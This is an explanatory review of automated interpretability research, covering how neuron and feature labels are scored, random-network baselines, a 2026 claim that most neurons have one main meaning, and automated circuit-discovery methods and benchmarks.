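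Detection tests whether a label picks out the right passages. A scoring model reads the label and several short passages, then predicts which ones activate the feature. Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right tokens within a passage. The scorer reads passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Correct examples mark the tokens that activate the feature. According to Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features and their labels, wrong examples mark random tokens, in the same proportion, in passages where the feature doesn't activate.

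Both tests are scored by counting right and wrong answers. Suppose the scorer accepts 8 of 10 activating passages and wrongly accepts 3 of 10 others. It is right on 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, so its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, against 0.51 for random labels. Showing the explainer the activation values, or asking it to reason step by step, made almost no difference.

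*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports about 5 times fewer tokens and 17 times less runtime than with simulation. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated the cost of labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2. The last column of the table applies the same rates to 16 million features, the size of the GPT-4 dictionary that Sharkey and colleagues discuss.

| Method | 1.5 million features | Per feature | 16 million features |
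|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents | $2.1 million |
| EleutherAI's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.6 cents | $91,000 |
| EleutherAI's, with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents | $14,000 |

Each label costs a tenth of a cent, so cost no longer limits labelling. EleutherAI also found that the labels resembled human-written ones, a better result than GPT-4's in 2023.

The scores that take less compute than simulation don't measure quite the same thing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.61 between the two, so each accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other. The difference could be an improvement, since simulation had faults. Neuronpedia notes that fuzzing uses both strongly and weakly activating passages, which partly fixes the case of the neuron that responds to law and food. It helps less with the "2001" mistake, because the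 passages that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", even a sample of 20 will include one only about 2% of the time.

A test can catch that kind of mistake if it generates the relevant text instead of relying on it to appear by chance. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method from Microsoft Research called Summarize and Score. A language model summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most, then writes new text to fit its summary. The score is the difference, in standard deviations, between the unit's average activation on this text and on unrelated text. Given the label "years 2000 and 2001", the model would presumably write some sentences containing "2001", and the neuron would not activate on them, which would lower the score. The researchers also tested the method on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew. It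 recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when they restricted the text it could draw on or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht caution that the researchers took that text from the same dataset as the correct descriptions, which may have inflated the result.

### Training the explainer, and explaining effects

Transluce, an interpretability company, reduced the compute needed for labeling in a different way, by training small models to write the labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that writes several explanations for each neuron, each from a different subset of the text that activates the neuron most, and keeps the best-scoring ones. The pipeline then trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those explanations. Another small model serves as the simulator.

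Training an explainer on a score makes the score's flaws matter more. If a broad label scores as well as an exact one, training won't favor the exact one, and a model trained on thousands of broad labels that scored best will probably write more of them. The Transluce pipeline also starts from the strongest activations, so it may have the same bias towards them as earlier methods.

All these methods explain when a feature is active, but that may not explain its effect on the model. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same text would activate it in either case. Intervention scoring, one of EleutherAI's new scores, addresses this by changing a feature's activation and checking whether the effects make sense to an interpreter. Paulo and colleagues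 report that it explains features the other methods miss, such as one that activates on text with no apparent pattern but has a clear effect on the output.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

EleutherAI's pipeline has become a standard tool, usually applied to a small sample of features. *Group-SAE* (2024), which proposes a way to train SAEs with less compute, uses it to check that the resulting SAEs are still interpretable. For each SAE, the researchers choose 64 features at random and record their activations on 10 million tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash explains each feature after seeing 20 passages of 32 tokens, half of which activate it, and also serves as the scorer for detection and fuzzing. The purpose has shifted since 2023, when Bills and colleagues wanted an explanation of each neuron. Here the researchers use the explanations only to compute an average score for the SAE's interpretability.

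Newer work also revises labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents start with a label from the usual pipeline and look for cases where it fails. For each candidate label, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not, and runs them through the model. The candidates are then ranked on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, the gap in activations and another model's opinion of whether the label is coherent. The agent uses the weakest measures to propose new labels, for up to four rounds. Matched controls are better than random passages because they test a label more precisely. A good control for "years 2000 and 2001", for example, would be a sentence that differs only in the year.

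One feature was first labeled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After revision, every leading label described it as responding to informal French, which the first label had missed. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" kept scoring about equally well, so the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one label.

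The overall figures are less convincing than these cases. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time, or somewhat less often if the revised labels resembled one another. These percentages are therefore not evidence that revision helps. A fairer test would compare the original with one revised label, chosen in advance, on prompts the agent had not seen while revising.

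### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

If researchers use explanation scores to grade SAEs, the scores should at least distinguish a trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on the activations of five versions of each of the Pythia language models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The first version was the ordinary trained model. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers that kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. The third was the same except that it kept the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network) and the matching matrix at the output. The fourth was the model at the start of training. The fifth was a control that was meant to fail. It had the trained weights, but every token got a new random list of numbers each time it appeared, so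 the word "papers" was represented differently each time.

For each SAE they chose 100 features at random, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked example higher than an incorrectly marked one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed close to guessing. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained network narrowed as the models grew. The detection scores and several standard measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, followed broadly similar patterns. The results stayed similar when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and varied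 the dictionary size. One SAE on the 1-billion-parameter model had such a small dictionary that it rebuilt the activations clearly worse, but its explanation scores stayed about the same.

The features suggest how a random network can do so well. One feature of an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and Llama wrote that the word often refers to written documents such as academic papers or court documents. A feature in another random network was active on "small", and its label was about words that describe size. These labels are roughly accurate, so a scorer can use them to find the right words, but they describe the input text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

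Heap and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the structure survives. If the input is a mixture of a few sparse causes $z$, then $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions of the causes. Multiplying by any matrix of random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which contains the same few causes in new directions, so an SAE can find them again. The nonlinear functions between layers complicate this, but in small experiments random networks kept the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it. They leave open whether the networks mainly preserve the structure of language or add some of their own.

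Heap and colleagues note that their test doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. They tested only Pythia, and others have found clear differences between trained and random networks elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by explanation scores, and work on models that play chess found much more meaningful structure with trained weights. But a high average score doesn't show that the language model learned the features. Paulo and colleagues did include a random baseline in 2024, an SAE with random weights, which scored only 0.55. That baseline shows that training the SAE matters, but not whether training the language model does, because it randomized only the SAE's weights.

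Heap and colleagues propose making random networks a routine comparison. Researchers would train a second SAE on a randomised copy of the model, run the same labelling pipeline on both SAEs, and report the difference. If the original SAE scored 0.80 and the SAE from the randomised copy scored 0.78 (invented figures), the evidence for learned features would be the 0.02 difference. Training the second SAE and labelling a small batch of its features would add a modest cost at current prices.

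They also want measures of how abstract a feature is, and try a simple one. For each feature, they add up its activation on each distinct token in its top examples and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. Entropy is low when one token accounts for most of the activation and high when the activation is spread over many tokens. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it mostly stayed low.

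High entropy alone is not a sign of a good feature, since the control had the highest entropy throughout and its labels explained almost nothing. The useful evidence came from individual features. In the random networks, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its label scored. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. An average over 100 features obscures this difference because both kinds of network also have single-word features. EleutherAI's pipeline flags features that depend on only a few distinct tokens and handles them separately, before spending money on explaining the rest. Scoring only the remaining features might separate trained networks from random ones better, but Heap and colleagues did not test that.

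## The 2026 claim that most neurons have one main meaning

The poor scores of 2023 helped persuade many researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on that study at OpenAI, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons were fine and that the tools and explanations were at fault. The essay appeared on the website of Goodfire, where he now works. It also revised his own earlier view, since he had co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that made a neuron responding to both cats and cars famous.

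Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and its language-model results preliminary. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reported that a technical companion paper was still to come. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that the essay separates its observations from its proposed explanations and its more speculative hopes. The claim that got the most attention is that interpretability might soon become far more tractable, and Cammarata himself labels it highly speculative.

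### The cat and car neuron

The neuron is 4e:55 in Inception v1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. For years it was the textbook example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. An introductory article on AISafety.info used it to explain polysemantic neurons and stated that, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no underlying feature.

Cammarata went back to the grid of images that activate the neuron most and looked for one thing they might all share. His answer is a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car comes to a point when photographed at an angle. He had studied the network for thousands of hours and spotted the pattern in about five seconds, according to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a page on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

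The description also fits images other than cats and cars, which makes it less likely to be an afterthought. The neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool table and the dobermann are the most persuasive cases. A dobermann looks much more like a cat than a pool table does, so a neuron for "cats and cars" should have responded to the dobermann and not the pool table.

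"V shape" may still be an incomplete description of the neuron. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. The neuron might respond equally to any V, or more strongly to a V that belongs to a cat or a car. Drawing the same outline as a cat's face, a car and a paper plane could test this. If all three produced the same activation, "V shape" would be a complete description. If the plane's activation were much weaker, the neuron would also carry some information about the object that the label omits.

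Cammarata says that Inception v1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each of which detects a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. This could change how researchers interpret the network's circuits. *Zoom In* found a car feature connected to many polysemantic neurons, which the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites as evidence for superposition. But a car feature would have the same connections if the network used one "pointing left" detector for both dogs and cars, without packing unrelated features into the same neuron.

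### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata thinks a neuron's mixed responses usually come from what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and can then extend to things related to those. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find that it responds to text both with and without "iy", and might well call it polysemantic.

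Ordinary training can explain why one neuron would detect both "diy" and "do it yourself". Training changes weights in small steps, and extending a neuron that already detects "diy" probably takes a smaller change than building a new detector for the longer phrase. The two phrases also call for similar continuations, so the model loses little accuracy by treating them alike.

Superposition would instead put unrelated features in one neuron, because they rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, copies of a model saved at different points in training should show a neuron gaining its meanings one after another, each close to the last. Under superposition, the second meaning could be about anything.

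In the finished network the two are harder to tell apart, because "related" is a loose term. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks random until someone notices that Italy makes all of them. Ball uses the example to show that a model may divide the world differently from people, but it also shows a risk. A persistent reader can find something in common among almost any six items, and will stop looking after finding it. "Made in Italy" becomes convincing only if it predicts new cases, such as activation on Italian tractors but not on German sports cars.

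Cammarata gives an example where further investigation seems to have revealed a neuron's main meaning. The neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64 (an encoding that turns text into strings that look random) and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and the Bengali fit the same pattern once he translated it. Base64 decoding has only one right answer, so this is better evidence of a single meaning than a clever phrase that happens to fit a list of examples.

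The essay lists superposition as one of five possible reasons for a neuron to look polysemantic, along with bad tools, bad explanations, poor learning by the network, and recursive generalisation. Early networks had design flaws that hurt learning in their deeper layers, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, and early methods of evaluating explanations could fail to distinguish a plausible explanation from a correct one.

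### The two audits

The first audit covers GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study. Cammarata took a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons and judged that about 70% of the sampled neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether the judgements are right.

The second covers Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's blog post on the essay, quotes the estimate that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, though many also have minor offshoots. Another 7% or so do two related things, and 2–4% are "not yet understood". Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to the companion paper.

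A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. In the toy networks described earlier, activations never fall below zero, so a neuron has only one end that matters. Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B work differently. Each one multiplies two weighted sums of its input $x$:

$$a = \phi(g \cdot x)\,(v \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $v$ are two lists of weights, and $\phi$ is a function that turns strongly negative numbers into values near zero. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. If the gate is 2, the activation is 6 when $v \cdot x$ is 3 and −6 when $v \cdot x$ is −3. The neuron adds $a$ times its output weights to the model's running total, so positive and negative activations push the total in opposite directions. For example, a neuron might have positive activations on formal writing and negative ones on slang.

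Pushing a neuron up can have quite different effects from pushing it down. The website *Neuron Persona Library* describes an experiment that pushed each of 442,368 neurons in a language model up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. This result is notable because Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer. But a hard push can disturb a model in ways that the neuron never does in normal use, and a changed reply doesn't show that the neuron has one meaning.

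Hindustan Times describes Cammarata working alongside modern AI tools, so the 70% is one researcher's judgement of the neurons, made with AI help. The companion paper will have to explain how he divided the work with the tools and what he counted as one meaning. Hyperdimensional expects that AI agents could do much of this analysis at a very large scale, but the 70% is weak evidence for that prediction because it doesn't separate the tools' contribution from Cammarata's.

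The percentages also depend on thresholds, as HeadTopics notes. A pole that gets 80% of its activation from legal text and 20% from recipes has one main job if the threshold is 75%, but not if it is 90%. None of the Qwen3 audit's three categories is for a pole with two unrelated jobs, so such a pole could only count as "not yet understood", or as having one main job if the second was small enough. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that nobody has found a good explanation yet. That may be true, but an audit that treats every apparent mixture as not yet explained can't count any of them as evidence for superposition.

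### Why 1.7% and 70% measure different things

Reports on the essay often compare its figures with the 1.7% of neurons that the 2023 study could interpret. That 1.7% is the 5,203 neurons out of 307,200 for which GPT-4's explanation captured more than half of the variance in the activations. The simulation score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variance explained, so half the variance corresponds to a score of about 0.71.

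| | 2023 study | GPT-2 XL audit | Qwen3-32B audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Test | GPT-4's explanation predicts at least half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with small offshoots |
| Judge | An automatic score | Cammarata, with AI tools | Goodfire's preliminary audit |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The 2023 test measured how well GPT-4's explanation predicted a neuron's activations token by token, while the 2026 audits check whether the neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can easily have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test. For example, a simulator given the explanation "words with pr" for the "pr" neuron would have to predict activity on a string of Base64, and it would predict none unless it could decode the string. The score would then be low even though the explanation was right.

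The 2023 test was lenient in one respect, because it emphasized the strongest activations and so let some neurons with several meanings pass. HeadTopics says that 1.7% was the figure by the "most generous measure". The actual share of neurons with one main meaning could therefore be higher or lower than 1.7%.

GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B also differ in age, size, design and training data, and the unit changes from a whole neuron to one of its two poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. Even those neurons have two jobs, one at each pole. The blogger thezvi considers the essay an important update but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

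Goodfire could easily make a fairer comparison by scoring its new explanations of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with the 2023 method. If the old rate held, only eight or nine of the 500 would score above 0.71, while the audit implies that about 350 have one main meaning. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, explanations of randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12. If the new explanations averaged 0.5, most people would accept that something real had changed, but an average of 0.15 would mean that the 70% mostly reflects a looser standard.

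### Whether understanding compounds

The most ambitious part of the essay is about speed. Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each piece in place constrains the ones around it. He also thinks that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He describes one that tracks the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. He concludes from this that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. Researchers would map everything and then look at how the network produces deceptive behaviour, instead of searching for "deception" among neurons nobody understands. He expects to find finer structure there than the word "deception" suggests.

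This argument has some merit. If a neuron has large positive weights from a wheel detector and a window detector, "cars" is a reasonable label and "legal text" is not. The connections rule out wrong labels without extra work, and more connections become useful as more neurons are labeled.

The benefit of checking labels against neighbouring neurons depends on how many wrong labels this catches. Suppose each label is right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and a behaviour depends on 20 neurons. The chance that all 20 labels are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the check catches and corrects half of the errors, the chance rises to 36%. If it catches and corrects 90% of them, the chance rises to 82%.

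Neuron labels can't check each other as strictly as crossword answers do, because labels in English don't have to match exactly. The neuron with wheels and windows could be for cars or for buses, and a label such as "vehicles" would fit with almost anything nearby. Neighbouring labels can also be consistent but wrong. If the "wheel" detector responds to any circle, including clocks and plates, the "car" label built on it will be wrong too, but the two labels will still seem to agree. This is a particular risk when AI agents do the labelling, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

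The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to interpret. Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that explanation scores fell steeply as the subject model grew, while Cammarata thinks larger models are easier to read. Both could be right, since a neuron about righteous bargains would rarely be active in a small sample of random text, and a token-by-token simulator would do badly on it. The rise from 70% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen3-32B fits his view, but too much else changed between the two audits to attribute the rise to size. Auditing several sizes of one model family by the same rules would be a better test. To test the compounding claim, a researcher could hide the labels of some neurons that people already understand, give an agent only the labels of their neighbours, and see whether its guesses get more accurate as more neighbours are labelled. Cammarata's impression of momentum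 comes from his own experience, and it is a good reason to run that test.

### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata already gives a partial answer in the essay, saying that when a neuron has two or three meanings, researchers should see them as a single group because the network probably treats them as similar.

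Whether that answer is good enough depends on what someone wants to learn from the neuron. It hardly matters which spelling activated the "do it yourself" neuron. But when 4e:55 is active, a researcher still can't tell from that neuron whether the picture contains a cat, a car or a pool table, and has to look at other neurons to find out. The V shape explains why the neuron responds to all three, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity that made polysemantic neurons a problem.

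Nanda's other objection is that understanding individual neurons doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* has a simpler example of meaning that lies in combinations. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Someone examining each neuron alone might label neuron 1, which responds to cats and chairs, "has four legs" and neuron 2, which responds to cats and bread, "soft". Both labels would pass an audit for one main meaning, but neither mentions cats. The number of combinations is also very large, since 1,000 neurons active at once form 499,500 pairs.

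Cammarata's idea of mapping the whole network is a reply to this, since a full map would include the connections. He also says he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, where what matters is what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. This brings him closer to Nanda, who argues that understanding has to include how neurons connect to form circuits. It also means that the share of neurons with a clear label is a poor measure of progress. Even the unexplained 2–4% of poles isn't a small number, since it would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons.

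Other research still assumes that mixed neurons are common. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) call polysemanticity widespread, and use several cooperating AI agents to explain neurons because a single pass struggles to capture a neuron's different concepts. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* claimed that every serious attempt to interpret neurons outside toy models had found polysemantic ones. It cited a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who trained simple detectors on the Pythia models and found that a few polysemantic neurons together could recover a concept cleanly. That result fits either hypothesis, because if no neuron stands for "cat" but several respond to pointed faces, fur and whiskers, a combination of them would detect cats whether or not each neuron had one meaning.

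Neurons are also only part of a language model. The running total that its layers share has no neurons of its own, so features could be in superposition there even if every neuron had one main meaning. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, took a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He thought the neuron layers were already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expected to need different tools for the running total and for attention, rather than one tool that works best for everything.

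Reactions to the essay split roughly by profession. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, welcomed it, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon said it might go down as a major moment in scientific history. According to a post that thezvi quotes, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, responded with a sceptical parable.

Goodfire has money at stake in the outcome. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and its products include a research agent at $1,000 a month. If neurons are readable and agents can read them, the company has a larger market. Its earlier essay, *On optimism for interpretability*, already presented understanding a network's internals as achievable. This is a reason to want an outside check, which is possible because the weights of both GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are public. A second team could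 draw its own 500 neurons, write the rules for "one main meaning" before looking at them, and have judges label each neuron without seeing one another's answers. It could also slip in artificial neurons, each made by adding the activations of two unrelated real ones. If the judges found one main meaning in most of those too, the 70% would reflect how the judges label neurons more than how GPT-2 XL works.

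## Finding and explaining circuits automatically

A label for a neuron or feature describes one part of a network. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know which parts produce it and what each contributes. Programs have located circuits in small models since 2023 without help from a language model. But explaining what the parts do requires forming and testing hypotheses, which AI agents have only recently begun to do.

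### How ACDC prunes a network

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified three steps that researchers had followed each time they found a circuit by hand. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a measure of success. They then decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into attention heads and blocks of neurons. Finally, they run a series of patching experiments to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the third step.

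One test case is the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and continues with a two-digit number above 17. The algorithm also needs corrupted prompts, in which the task is absent. For Greater-Than, these are sentences that make no two-digit ending wrong.

ACDC treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and an edge connects each node to every later node that can read its output. Edges can skip layers, because every node adds its output to the same running total. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

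1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
2. Take one edge into the current node and replace the activation it carries with the stored one.
3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities now are from those of the intact model.
4. If this distance grew by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

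In symbols, ACDC deletes an edge if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full network, $H$ is what remains of it so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.02 and the deletions so far have brought the divergence to 0.10. If the next deletion raises it to 0.11, the edge goes. If the one after that would raise it to 0.25, the edge stays. Small losses can add up, since a hundred deletions that each pass the test could together cost almost 2.

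On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. This was a good result for 2023, but the model was small and people had already worked out the behaviour. Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers, ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. It also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, which the hand-made circuit for indirect objects includes.

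The order of the tests can also affect the result. Suppose two heads carry the same information and either is enough. ACDC cuts the first, detects no change and deletes it, which makes the second essential. The final circuit then includes only one of the two heads, and the order of testing determines which. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results.

### Estimating every edge at once

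ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all activations together. In Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the estimated effect of patching an edge is

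$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L$ is a measure of the output, and $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the edge's activations on the normal and corrupted prompts. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients. The method then ranks all the edges by the size of this estimate and keeps the top ones.

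The estimate assumes that the output changes along a straight line. This assumption can fail for the toy car neuron from earlier (wheels plus half the windows minus 1, and never below zero). On a bicycle, with wheels at 3 and windows at 0, the car neuron is at 2. Each unit of wheel activation adds 1, so the gradient predicts that setting the wheels to 0 lowers the car neuron by 3. The real drop is 2, because the neuron can't go below zero. On a picture with neither wheels nor windows, the sum is −1, so the neuron is off and the gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts that adding wheels at 3 would do nothing, but the neuron would rise to 2.

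The same kind of error appears in real models. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were, on average, about twice as large. The method also can't use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so all its gradients are zero there.

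Even so, attribution patching recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. One likely reason is that the method only needs to rank the important edges near the top, which it can do even when its estimates of the edges' effects are wrong. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept improved the result further. Syed and colleagues point out that the human-found circuits are imperfect, and that scoring against them is impossible for tasks nobody has studied yet.

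### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores circuits without comparing them to a circuit found by people. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, which is an altered prompt used to produce the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit.

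The score is based on faithfulness, which compares a circuit $C$ with the full network $N$:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the answer to the altered prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge patched. If the full network scores 4, the fully patched one −4 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit that leaves out the heads that push against the right answer can score above 1, because its preference for that answer can be stronger than the full model's.

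Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures. Each method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and they plot faithfulness against size. The first measure is the area under this curve, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and the line at 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the model. The second measure is more relevant for explaining a model.

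The table shows the second measure for some of the methods. Zero is best.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | no result | no result | no result |
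| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Filtering unstable edges (November 2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | no result |

Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two activations. For the bicycle, five evenly spaced points from 3 down to 0.6 have slopes of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.8. The estimated drop is then 2.4 instead of 3, closer to the true drop of 2. The version in the table takes its steps on the input instead of on each activation, so it needs only a few extra runs of the model. It did best on average across the benchmark.

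Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues could run it only on the two smallest models, and they had to use fewer examples. The smaller sample may explain its poor result on Qwen. Another reason could be that it tests each edge separately, while testing a circuit means removing thousands of edges together.

The last row of the table comes from a public competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another resampled the data and dropped edges whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. The first two teams beat the earlier methods in several cases, but there was "no clear winner",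 and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

Their results on the other measure show that a high score does not necessarily mean a circuit matches the model. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, but attribution patching with integrated gradients reached 3.20 on indirect objects in Gemma 2. These circuits therefore prefer the right answer far more strongly than Gemma 2 itself does.

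### Anthropic's attribution graphs

These methods usually work with whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, each of which may do several things. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), use features as nodes instead. Barez and colleagues classify this approach as circuit discovery with replacement models.

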